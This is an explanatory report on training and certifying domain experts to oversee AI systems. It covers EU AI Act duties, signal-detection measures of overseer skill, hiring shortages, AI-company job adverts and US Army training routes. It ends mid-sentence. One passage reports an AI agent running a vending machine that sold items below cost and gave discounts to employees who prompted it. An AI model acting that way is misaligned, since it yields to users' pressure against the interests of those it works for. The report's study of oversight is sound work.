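# Training and certifying domain experts to oversee AI in high-stakes work

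## What does overseeing an AI system require a person to know?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system's work with the knowledge and authority to correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, banks and public agencies assign people, called overseers, to do this where a wrong output could injure a patient or deprive someone of a job or a loan. European Union law will require human oversight for many such uses from December 2027. An overseer may be a domain expert or an engineer. A domain expert, such as a physician or an army officer, has training and experience in the work the AI is used for. "Engineer" here means anyone whose main training is in building, testing or analysing AI systems.

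*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in an emergency department who works through a queue of head CT scans that an AI tool has already analyzed. The tool highlights regions where it detects signs of bleeding, attaches a probability score and moves suspicious scans up the queue. The failures listed in the paper differ in who could notice them. The tool may flag a harmless calcium deposit, which can look as bright on CT as fresh blood, or miss a bleed with an unusual appearance. Catching either error requires the ability to read the scan, which an engineer would not gain from having full access to the model.

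Other failures are not visible in the scan. The scores may be miscalibrated, so that perhaps only 70 per cent of the scans the tool rates at 90 per cent contain a bleed. Accuracy may fall when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. A technical fault may keep images from reaching the AI server, and a scan the tool never read can look much like one it cleared. Experience in reading scans, even thirty years of it, gives a radiologist no particular reason to suspect these problems.

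Catching some errors requires both kinds of knowledge. The radiologist can easily see that a patient has had brain surgery, and the engineer knows from test results that the tool performs worse on such patients, but only someone who puts the two facts together will discount the tool's output for that patient. To do that, the radiologist needs AI literacy, which is enough knowledge of an AI system's workings and failures to use and question its output, but not necessarily to build the system. A hybrid is a person who has both the domain expertise and the AI knowledge that a role needs. The alternative is pairing, in which a domain expert and an engineer split the role and work together.

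People who know enough to catch an AI system's errors may also fail to use that knowledge because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a radiologist with a full caseload who has seen the tool give correct results for months may stop looking closely at the scans it doesn't flag, despite still being able to read them.

### Checking outputs, monitoring the system, assessing it before release

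The radiologist in the example checks single outputs while the system is in use, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. The competences they list for it are mostly medical: skill in reading head CTs and the ability to combine the AI's output with the patient's history under time pressure. The AI knowledge they list is limited to this tool. The radiologist should know what it is for, where its performance drops and what its typical failures look like.

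Monitoring a system in aggregate requires different skills from reviewing individual cases. Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers look across many cases for changes in alert rates, clusters of disagreement between the tool and its users, or odd patterns after a software update. A tool that does worse for one group of patients may look fine case by case, with the problem visible only in the totals. Finding such problems takes audit and incident investigation skills, some statistics, and an understanding of how such models behave. It also takes domain knowledge. A dashboard can show that alerts have doubled since March, but someone still has to read scans to find out whether the extra alerts were right.

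The same division appears in a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager who listens to one recording can suspect that this happened to that applicant. A technician who tracks scores by group can see whether the problem is systematic, and compliance officers then judge whether the pattern amounts to unfair treatment.

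Assessing a system before release requires yet another kind of knowledge. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns legal requirements into checks that an assessor can run. One is to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time, which an engineer could do on a test bench. Another is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which seems to require involving people who know the job.

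EU law requires both kinds of knowledge from outside assessors, known as notified bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a list of codes that these bodies must use to state what they are competent to assess. Some codes refer to product law, such as the rules on medical devices, and others to the underlying technology. Systems that process images and video have one code, generative AI has another, and agentic AI falls under a code for emerging technologies. A body that assesses the head-CT tool would therefore need to cover both the product and the type of AI. The organisation can meet this requirement with several specialists, so no single employee needs both kinds of expertise.

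All of this assumes that the overseer has an output to review. AI agents carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal with little supervision, often with no point at which the overseer can do this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock to demand, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who prompted it, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. The problem was the series of decisions more than any one sale. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might also need guardrails in place before deployment. For such systems, the overseer needs to know how to set limits and read records, since there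 may be no time to check each step.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa are among the countries with laws that call for human involvement in AI decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes these laws as less specific than the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. The Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

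Article 14 is addressed to providers. Under Article 14(4) they must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in a given situation not to use the output, or to override or reverse it;
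- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The list is mostly about the AI. It does not mention medical or financial expertise, but point (d) requires it, because a person who cannot make a diagnosis has no basis for reversing one. The requirement for domain expertise comes from Article 26(2), under which deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The paragraph does not specify any qualification or how much competence is necessary. Deployers can learn about the particular system from its instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must include the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people.

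One provision does require at least two competent and trained people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition at a distance, before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The people confirming the match all do the same job, whereas in the pairing described above each person brings knowledge that the other lacks.

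Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely, to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not. It took effect in February 2025, and the EU rewrote it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both versions. The old article required "measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on the organisation's behalf. The new one requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" in the same people, and adds that organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Under both versions, organisations must consider people's existing knowledge and training, the setting in which they will use the AI, and the people they will use it on.

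The stated reason for the change is that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones most. In return, the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The amendment does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. An employer therefore has a weaker duty towards staff in general than towards anyone it names as an overseer.

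The firmer duty is not yet in force. The European Union moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to two later dates, which stand in the Official Journal text of the amended Article 113:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

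A tool like the one that reads head CTs would ordinarily count as a medical device, so the later date would apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and in those areas it may limit Articles 9 to 15, which include the provider's duty on human oversight. That power does not cover Article 26, so the hospital would still have to pick a competent overseer. Neither duty applies to systems already on the market before the start date until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

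The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its requirements don't apply to an officer who oversees a targeting aid. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They judge its oversight provisions a poor fit for software meant to run largely on its own.

### What has to be in place for oversight to work

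The law lists abilities but doesn't explain how a person comes to exercise them. Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers from computing, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, try to explain this. They describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. They judge the success of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

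On this account, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation, and that the action be feasible with the time and resources at hand. Training can help with noticing, interpreting and skill. It does not help a radiologist whose screen never shows that the images failed to reach the server, and it does little for one whose department rewards speed.

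The framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task, a model from the psychology of perception that is worth spelling out because it shows what "better at oversight" ought to mean. An overseer can go wrong by letting a bad output through or by overriding a good one. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects and F the share of correct outputs that the overseer also rejects. The standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

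d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. Suppose one overseer rejects 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 20 per cent of correct ones. Another rejects 95 per cent of wrong outputs but also 48 per cent of correct ones. The second catches more errors, yet d′ is about 1.7 for both. The second is more suspicious and no more discerning. A course that only teaches people to distrust AI could produce exactly that shift, and a count of errors caught would make it look like a success.

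The framework is based on reasoning and has not been tested in an experiment. It was tried out by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. The hiring example revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This is useful, but it doesn't show that organisations which follow the framework catch more errors.

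### Why a training record is weak evidence

The easiest way for an auditor to check whether a hospital meets Article 26(2) is to look for a certificate of attendance. Langer and colleagues imagine the checklist that could result, with entries recording that the overseer has had adequate training or knows about automation bias. Such entries are easy to verify, but an overseer could meet all of them and still keep approving wrong outputs.

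Bauer (2026) makes the point more bluntly in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calling procedure "a poor proxy" for the capability that Article 14 requires. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and is arguing for contractual guarantees, so has some interest in finding the paperwork inadequate, but the legal reading seems sound. Bauer cites draft Commission guidelines under which adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output. The standard concerns what the person can do, which attendance records do not show.

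The alternative is to watch overseers at work. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when needed and override accurately. A planted-error test is a controlled version in which examiners put known mistakes into AI output and count how many the overseer catches. If the test also includes many correct outputs, it can measure both H and F.

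Such testing is expensive because it needs people who know how to run and interpret user studies, and a result from one setting may not carry over to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat it, since a software update or a change of staff could make the last result out of date. Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors start with a checklist and turn to empirical testing where the answers are not clear enough. This saves money, but well-kept training records would look like a clear answer, so auditors would not go on to test.

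## Why are these roles hard to fill?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes hiring difficulties in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, which employs an estimated 12,500 people in Britain. Assurance providers told officials that it was hard to find staff with the full range of skills the work needs, which may include machine learning, law and technical standards. Smaller firms in particular struggled to attract and keep such people. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that every kind of AI auditor also needs specialist knowledge of the sectors they work in. The roadmap draws on roundtables and commissioned research, so it reflects what employers reported rather than a count of vacancies.

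### How requirements multiply

A job can have very few candidates even when no single requirement is extremely rare, because each requirement removes some of the people who met the others. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a country has 10,000 senior practitioners in a sensitive field. Of these, 3 per cent know AI well, 20 per cent of that group would change jobs, and 30 per cent of those willing to move would pass the security clearance and independence checks:

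10,000 × 0.03 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 18

If training raised the 3 per cent to 10 per cent, there would be 60 candidates. Changing one number at a time shows how much each requirement costs:

| Change to the invented example | Candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 10 per cent know AI well | 60 |
| Everyone who knows AI well would move | 90 |
| Everyone willing to move passes the checks | 60 |
| The job requires no AI knowledge | 600 |

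The calculation is only right if each percentage describes the people who passed the previous step. Percentages for the whole profession can be badly misleading, because the traits are often related. Scientists at a weapons laboratory are likely to hold a clearance already, so the checks might remove hardly anyone for a nuclear post. A pass rate of 90 per cent would leave 54 candidates instead of 18. The percentage for the whole profession can also be too high. Physicians who know AI well may have learned it while advising companies that sell it, and would then fail an independence check more often than other physicians. A pass rate of 10 per cent would leave only 6 candidates.

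The 3 per cent figure also depends on what "knowing AI well" means. The radiologist in the head-CT example needed only AI literacy. Far more people could meet that standard than could build the tool, so an employer who confuses the two will underestimate how many qualified candidates there are.

### Surveys and public audits

Most of the available figures count AI or digital staff in general, not people who combine AI with another profession. For Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), a consultancy working for the UK government contacted 3,940 organisations, received 119 replies (3 per cent) and held 20 interviews. Of the organisations that replied, 35 per cent were struggling to fill AI roles. The main barriers were candidates' insufficient work experience (31 per cent) and technical skill (30 per cent), and senior posts were especially hard to fill. Participation was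 voluntary, so firms with hiring trouble may have been more likely to reply. Because 93 per cent of respondents were small or medium-sized and two thirds were developing AI to sell, the results are weak evidence about hiring in a hospital or a bank.

The British public sector reports more difficulty. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) cites a National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, 70 per cent of which named recruiting and retaining people with AI skills as a barrier to using AI. The committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, also reports that about half the roles advertised in the civil service's digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled, though these were digital jobs of all kinds.

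Progress since then is hard to judge. In a July letter to the committee, Mian (2026), the senior official at the UK's science and technology department, put digital staff at about 5 per cent of the civil service, against a goal of 10 per cent by 2030. Mian also conceded that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills, without which the shortage cannot be measured.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that officials at all five agencies reviewed had limited access to subject matter experts. GAO looked closely at 13 AI purchases, but the sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it doesn't represent the whole government. Officials at Veterans Affairs who were buying a system to speed up benefits decisions struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors.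 At Homeland Security, a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts delayed work on a tool that detects unusual network activity.

These officials mostly used "subject matter experts" to mean technical people. An agency that pays benefits presumably has staff who understand benefits, but it lacks people who can question the vendor's model. AI companies have plenty of engineers but have to look outside the company for people who understand weapons.

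### What AI companies ask for

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse of its models, in fields including explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams. These specialists mostly test models, set limits and look for misuse across many users. Their work is closer to the pre-release assessment and monitoring described earlier than to checking one output at a time. Four adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI show how differently employers can divide such work.

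The most demanding is Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic listed fifteen points that would make someone a good fit. They include:

- deep expertise in nuclear physics, nuclear engineering or nuclear security;
- experience with weapons effects, fuel cycles or radiation detection;
- familiarity with the programmes of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile;
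- experience of managing large nuclear security programmes or research portfolios;
- the ability to work with classified information;
- a strong foundation in modern machine-learning frameworks.

Anthropic advertised a role that required both nuclear security and machine learning expertise, which it acknowledged was "a rare combination". The duties included training specialised models and writing production-quality Python code, and the salary was $315,000 to $340,000. Anthropic told applicants not to rule themselves out if they did not meet every requirement.

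Most of the fifteen points on the list are related, so a nuclear specialist who meets one is more likely to meet others. If the points were unrelated and a specialist had an even chance of meeting each, only about one in 33,000 would meet them all. Someone who has run a government nuclear security programme, for example, has probably handled classified information and dealt with several agencies. Machine learning is the point that such a career is least likely to cover.

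Anthropic did not list machine learning among the requirements for another post, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), which offered $245,000 to $285,000. It wanted a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, with a focus on explosives or chemical weapons, and at least five to eight years' experience in defence against them. It also wanted knowledge of how explosives are used in dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material, and a record of turning technical knowledge into safety policy. The person hired would design tests of what the models can do and work with software engineers on tools to detect dangerous requests.

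OpenAI has advertised separately for biosafety expertise and AI expertise. Its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* would lead attempts to get dangerous biological help out of its models. The job required at least eight years of technical experience in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) work, deep expertise in biosafety or a neighbouring field, and enough technical fluency to work with engineers. Experience of AI safety evaluation was listed as "nice to have". Pay was $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity. For its *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI sought experience in machine-learning research engineering, in building applications on language models, or in another technical field relevant to AI risk, but did not ask for any biology or chemistry. The researcher would join the Preparedness team, one of the teams the biosafety specialist would work with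 to follow up findings.

The job adverts show what the companies wanted and would pay, but not how many people applied or how long the posts stayed open. They are therefore weak evidence of scarcity, except where Anthropic acknowledges a shortage.

### Pay

Public employers pay much less than private ones. The Public Accounts Committee reports that technical architects, who design large computer systems, earned 35 per cent less in the public sector than in the private sector, a gap of about £30,000 a year. The gap may be wider for someone who also knows weapons or biology. Axios put most of the Anthropic openings in the middle to upper $200,000s and found OpenAI offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Manager, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives and Advanced Weapons* post had a salary of $375,000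 to $455,000.

Employers other than AI companies also compete for these experts. According to PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026), British adverts for specialist AI roles rose from 112,000 to 180,000 in 2025, while vacancies across the economy fell by 6.6 per cent. PwC attributes the rise to "AI user" roles, for specialists who apply AI rather than build it. Hospitals and regulators looking for a domain expert with some AI knowledge are therefore recruiting in the fastest-growing part of the market.

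### Seniority, clearance and independence

Raising pay cannot quickly increase the number of people with long experience. A student who began a chemistry doctorate in 2026 and finished in five years would have the five to eight years of practice that Anthropic wanted between 2036 and 2039. The EU's first oversight duties will have applied for at least eight years by then. For the next decade, employers who insist on seniority will have to choose from people already well into their careers.

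Security clearance requirements rule out some candidates and delay others. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, lists slow hiring among the known barriers to bringing technical staff into government, particularly for roles that need clearance. Candidates who have to wait may take another offer. Gardiner & Theobald found that clearance requirements also limit recruitment from abroad, which 38 per cent of the organisations in its survey used. Nationality can matter even when a role doesn't need clearance. OpenAI restricted its biological and chemical risks researcher post to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, because the work might involve export-controlled technology.

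Conflicts of interest are harder to document. An outside assessor should not have a stake in the system, yet people often learn how a system fails by helping to build or sell it. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the federal AI applications in full use for which agencies gave such details. Many of the people who know those applications best therefore work, or have worked, for a vendor. A waiting period or a rule against holding shares could make some of them eligible. None of the surveys here measures how many candidates are lost to conflicts of interest, so the 30 per cent in the invented example could be far off for any real post.

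### Missing career ladders

A mid-career physician or bank examiner who wants to move into AI oversight has no obvious next step. The UK government found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. Existing occupational standards cover the relevant skills but do not mention AI audit or explain how to combine those skills. Assurance providers train auditors themselves, partly because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. A small firm may have nobody to do this training. The government plans to build a recognised profession, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework.

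Brookings names limited chances of promotion as another barrier in the US government, where several schemes hire technologists for fixed terms. A specialist who leaves medicine for a two-year post may give up chances of promotion there without gaining any in government.

It's not clear that employers feel the lack of training and certification as strongly as the people they hope to hire. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Only 13 per cent named the absence of professional training or certification as a challenge in governing AI. The report's chart shows that 31 per cent named a shortage of qualified AI professionals, although its summary gives 23.5 per cent.

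### Is the shortage the employers' own doing?

A sceptic could say that there are enough capable people, but employers pay them too little or describe jobs nobody could do. Pay does seem to be part of the problem for public bodies, since Mian's department has promised to reform it for digital specialists. In the IAPP survey, budget constraints came up about as often as the shortage of professionals, at 32 per cent.

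Some public employers are short of staff partly because they have lost or failed to seek the people they need. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the US tax agency without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools, and that it had no workforce plan for AI. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal technical job adverts since 2016, of which about 1,600 mentioned AI. From the start of 2025 to its April 2026 report, it found only 160 adverts for full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. Many earlier recruits were still on probation when the government cut its workforce in 2025, which made them easier to dismiss, though Brookings could not establish how many left.

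Still, pay mostly determines which employer gets the existing experts. In the invented example, a salary high enough to attract all 300 practitioners who know AI well would produce 90 eligible candidates, and each one who moved would leave a gap elsewhere. Anthropic was offering more than $300,000 when it described the combination of nuclear and machine-learning skills it wanted as rare, so low pay probably doesn't explain that case.

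The criticism of job design is stronger. OpenAI's two job adverts and Anthropic's chemical weapons post show that well-funded employers do not always insist on a hybrid. The IAPP report describes large companies dividing AI governance work among several roles, while small ones look for one person to cover all of it. Some of the demand for hybrids may come from employers that can afford only one post.

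In the hypothetical pool, dropping the AI requirement raises the number of candidates from 18 to 600, a larger increase than any change in pay or clearance could bring. But the job still requires knowledge of AI, so the employer must either teach the new recruit or pair them with a colleague who already understands it. Those colleagues were in short supply at Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security.

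## What training routes exist, and how long do they take?

Training a domain expert in AI can take from a week to several years, depending on whether the employer wants someone who can use AI tools, question them or build them. The US armed forces run programmes of very different lengths, and they also recruit technologists and teach them to be officers. Most of these programmes prepare people to build or operate AI systems, which covers only part of what oversight involves.

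### Courses of about a week

In spring 2026 the US Army Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers, taught a new 48-hour elective called AI Basics. Hauck (2026), in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, reports that 130 students completed it. The instructors accepted people at any level, and nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. The students included chaplains, military police and medical officers, as well as people from intelligence and signals.

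The course begins with how large language models work, including how they take in data and what tokens are (the small pieces of text a model processes). Students then build an AI agent to solve a problem in their next unit. One civil affairs officer who had hardly used AI before built an agent to help analyse the growing amount of data that small detachments collect. According to the instructors, every student met the learning objectives.

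Hauck writes for the college's public affairs office, so the article is unlikely to dwell on weaknesses. It compares AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart and to handle when it malfunctions, but describes no exercise in spotting an agent's malfunctions. A finished agent shows that an officer can get software to do a job. The college would need something like a planted-error test to find out whether the officer would notice the software doing the job badly.

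In 2025, the Army Research Laboratory ran a course on the fundamentals of AI and machine learning that seems to have lasted about a week. Twenty-five mid-career soldiers and three civilians attended, according to the U.S. Army's *Army scientists train Soldiers on how to leverage AI technologies* (2025).

### Programmes of several months to a year

Ten U.S. Army warrant officers became the service's first robotics technicians in October 2026, after 19 weeks of training at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (Slayton, 2026) describes lessons in coding, operating uncrewed systems, countering enemy ones, and making machines that navigate without GPS or radio signals. For the final task, students designed, 3D-printed and coded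 a robotic system in field conditions.

The graduates will operate new weapons and advise commanders in special operations units. The Army wants to expand the field, and on 1 October its acting secretary ordered new posts for robotics technicians in all units that could use them. Students end the course by building something, as in the staff college's elective, but during the 19 weeks they also practise operating such machines, which should give them more chances to see the machines fail.

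The Marine Corps selects a few people at a time for an AI fellowship at the Naval Postgraduate School. It chose five in December 2025, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *2026.1 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2025), and three more in June 2026: an enlisted Marine, an officer and a civilian employee. Applicants submit a project, and the selection criteria include its impact, the applicant's career progression and the needs of the service, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2026). The notice doesn't give the fellowship's length, but two intakes in six months, with a handover from the outgoing fellows, suggest a year or less.

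The Army's AI Technician Program lasts 12 months and leads to a certificate. Chapman (2022), in *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates*, reports that 16 people graduated in its second class. They then had to serve two to three years at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center in Pittsburgh, building AI products for other soldiers.

### Graduate study

The Army's AI Scholars programme, started in 2019, takes about twenty officers a year. They spend two years on a graduate degree, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, and another two at the integration centre. Chapman counted 25 graduates in the first class, who had studied information systems management or computational data science.

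In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, a graduate of the programme, supports its aims but criticises how the Army runs it. The Army has struggled to fill even this small number of places. It nominated twenty officers in Fairbank's year, and Carnegie Mellon rejected twelve as academically uncompetitive. The most technical track had room for ten people a year but admitted only three in 2021.

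Officers who do get in may fall behind in their careers. A captain has about four and a half years before the board that decides on promotion to major, but the requirements take at least five and a half years: four for the programme, six months of military schooling and at least a year in a key post.

The Army promoted four of the first seven scholars to come up for promotion on time, whereas more than 80 per cent of captains normally succeed. Seven people are too few to prove much, since four or fewer would succeed about 15 per cent of the time even if each had an 80 per cent chance. The timetable is better evidence that the programme holds people back, because it applies to every scholar who follows the standard path.

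Part of the trouble is that the Army picks scholars before they have met the usual requirements for promotion. It does so because younger officers remember more of their technical education and have more years left to use the training. US medicine uses the opposite order in clinical informatics, the subspecialty concerned with health data and the software that handles it. Physicians usually enter through a two-year fellowship after completing a residency in another specialty. The fellowship covers health information systems in general, with AI as one part.

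### The Army's 49B career field

AI Scholars had no permanent career field until 31 October 2025, when the Army created one, coded 49B, for officers in AI and machine learning. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* reports that officers with at least a few years' service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026. The Army planned to reclassify the selected officers by 1 October and expected them to complete the transition the following year.

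Officers applied through the Voluntary Transfer Incentive Program, which the Army uses to move serving officers into branches that need them. Slayton (2026), in *Army creates new AI-focused career field for officers*, found no specific entry requirements beyond eligibility for that programme, although the Army said that a technical or academic background in AI would help. The Army may later admit warrant officers too.

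In *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025), the U.S. Army promises "rigorous graduate-level training" and practical experience of building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. The announcement does not give a number of hours, a syllabus or a final assessment. The officers' work will include helping commanders make decisions faster, improving supply and maintenance, and fielding and managing battlefield robots. Managing robots is the closest of these to oversight as defined here. Officers who have built AI systems should know a good deal about how they fail, but the announcement does not mention training in when to overrule a system.

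Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* reports that officers who transfer must serve three years on active duty after they finish training. That gives the Army time to benefit from the training before a private employer can hire the officer.

The Army did not say in advance how many officers it wanted from the first 49B selection, and it seems to have published no count of those it chose, though the date for reclassifying them has passed. Without a count, there is no way to judge whether 49B draws more people than the twenty or so a year in AI Scholars.

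Fairbank welcomes the new field, 49B, but is concerned that if every officer who knows AI moves into it, the other branches will lose people who understand both AI and the branch's own work. At the integration centre, infantry officers built the best tools for the infantry and logisticians built the best tools for logistics, because they had dealt with the problems themselves. Fairbank prefers the logistics branch's approach, which now counts work as a data engineer or analyst towards promotion. That change attracted two AI Scholars from other branches.

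### Bringing engineers into the Army

The Army also commissions civilians directly as officers, at ranks up to colonel, based on their education and experience. It has long recruited doctors, lawyers and chaplains this way. Lincoln (2026), in *Army modernizes Direct Commissioning Program to accelerate access to critical talent*, describes how the Army has extended the program to data science, AI, robotics and other technical fields. In May and June 2026, a selection board considered 60 candidates from fields including AI. The process, which sometimes took years, now takes under six months.

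Direct commissions are still rare. The Army had commissioned 7,300 officers by late July, only 75 of them directly, according to the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* (Thayer, 2026). One of the 75 was a 39-year-old machine-learning engineer from Meta who became a major in the Army Reserve.

According to the recruiting page for the U.S. Army's *Direct Commission Program*, recruits take a six-week commissioning course, then a basic course whose length depends on their branch. The Corps of Engineers says its new lieutenants train for 24 weeks and its captains for 30, while majors need further staff education. These recruits mostly design and build structures, so the figures show how long one branch takes to turn a professional into an officer, not how long AI engineers in particular would need.

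The Army tells applicants that the programme will not train them in the position itself, so they must already have the technical skills. The courses teach them how to serve as officers. Some posts also require prior domain knowledge. For example, the branch that advises commanders on nuclear weapons requires a master's degree in nuclear engineering or physics, so a software engineer without one could not use this route to learn the subject.

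People can hold a military rank without the experience that usually comes with it. According to Fairbank's figures, an officer usually takes about ten years from commissioning to become a major. A technologist who enters at that rank has the same authority after a few months of military training. Officers spend those years learning how units behave under pressure, which an overseer would need to know to recognise that an AI system's plan could not work.

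Working next to career soldiers may make up for some of the gap. The engineer from Meta was due to join the Army Software Factory in Austin, Texas, where soldiers and people from industry work side by side, its director told Thayer. This arrangement is close to pairing, although Thayer's example concerns building software rather than checking what an AI system does. The factory recently replaced handwritten records of parachute jumps with a digital system.

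Two other schemes are further from ordinary oversight work. Detachment 201 brings senior technology executives into the Army Reserve as part-time advisers. Sampson (2026), in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*, reports that three new members joined in June 2026, adding to four from the year before who included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* reports that the first four advised on munitions supply data and defence against drones. Members must complete ethics training and disclose their finances, which addresses the conflicts of interest such recruits bring. Nicholas (2026), in *Army Pilot Program Aims to Train Civilian Tech Professionals in Cyber Operations*, describes the second scheme, a pilot to train civilian technologists in cyber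 operations, which are much closer to their own field than infantry or logistics.

| Programme | Who enters | Length of training | People trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basics elective | Staff officers | 48 hours | 130 in 2026 |
| Robotics technician | Warrant officers | 19 weeks | 10 in the first class |
| AI Technician Program | Mostly soldiers | 12 months, then a posting of 2–3 years | 16 in the second class |
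| AI Scholars | Junior officers | 2 years, then a posting of 2 years | About 20 a year |
| Direct commission, engineer branch | Civilian professionals | 24 weeks (lieutenant) or 30 (captain) | 75 across all branches by late July 2026 |

The table does not show whether one direction is faster, because the programs teach different things. A professional learns the basics of being an officer in 24 weeks, while an officer learns to build AI systems in two years of graduate school. A fair comparison would measure how long each person took to reach the same standard at the same oversight task.

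### What an overseer's syllabus would contain

That standard depends on the overseer's role. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer may not be the person who operates the system. The radiologist who uses the head-CT tool does both jobs. A safety officer who watches results for the whole hospital might need someone else to switch the tool off, and should know whom to ask.

General lessons about AI cover only a little of what trainees need to know to oversee a particular system. A radiologist can know what a token is without knowing that the hospital's tool does worse on patients who have had brain surgery. Trainees need to see real errors from the system they will oversee, including faults that leave no trace in the output, such as scans that never reached the server. They also need to see plenty of correct outputs that look odd, or they may learn only to be more suspicious.

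Test statistics belong in the syllabus because even experienced professionals can easily misread them. Suppose a system raises an alarm when it detects a problem that is present in 1 per cent of cases. The alarm's sensitivity is 90 per cent, which means that it sounds in 90 per cent of the cases with the problem. Its specificity is 95 per cent, so it stays silent in 95 per cent of the cases without the problem. It would be natural to assume that such an alarm is usually right. In 10,000 cases, this is what happens:

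| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No problem | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are right, or about 15 per cent. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because the small error rate applies to a very large group. In general, if p is the share of cases with the problem,

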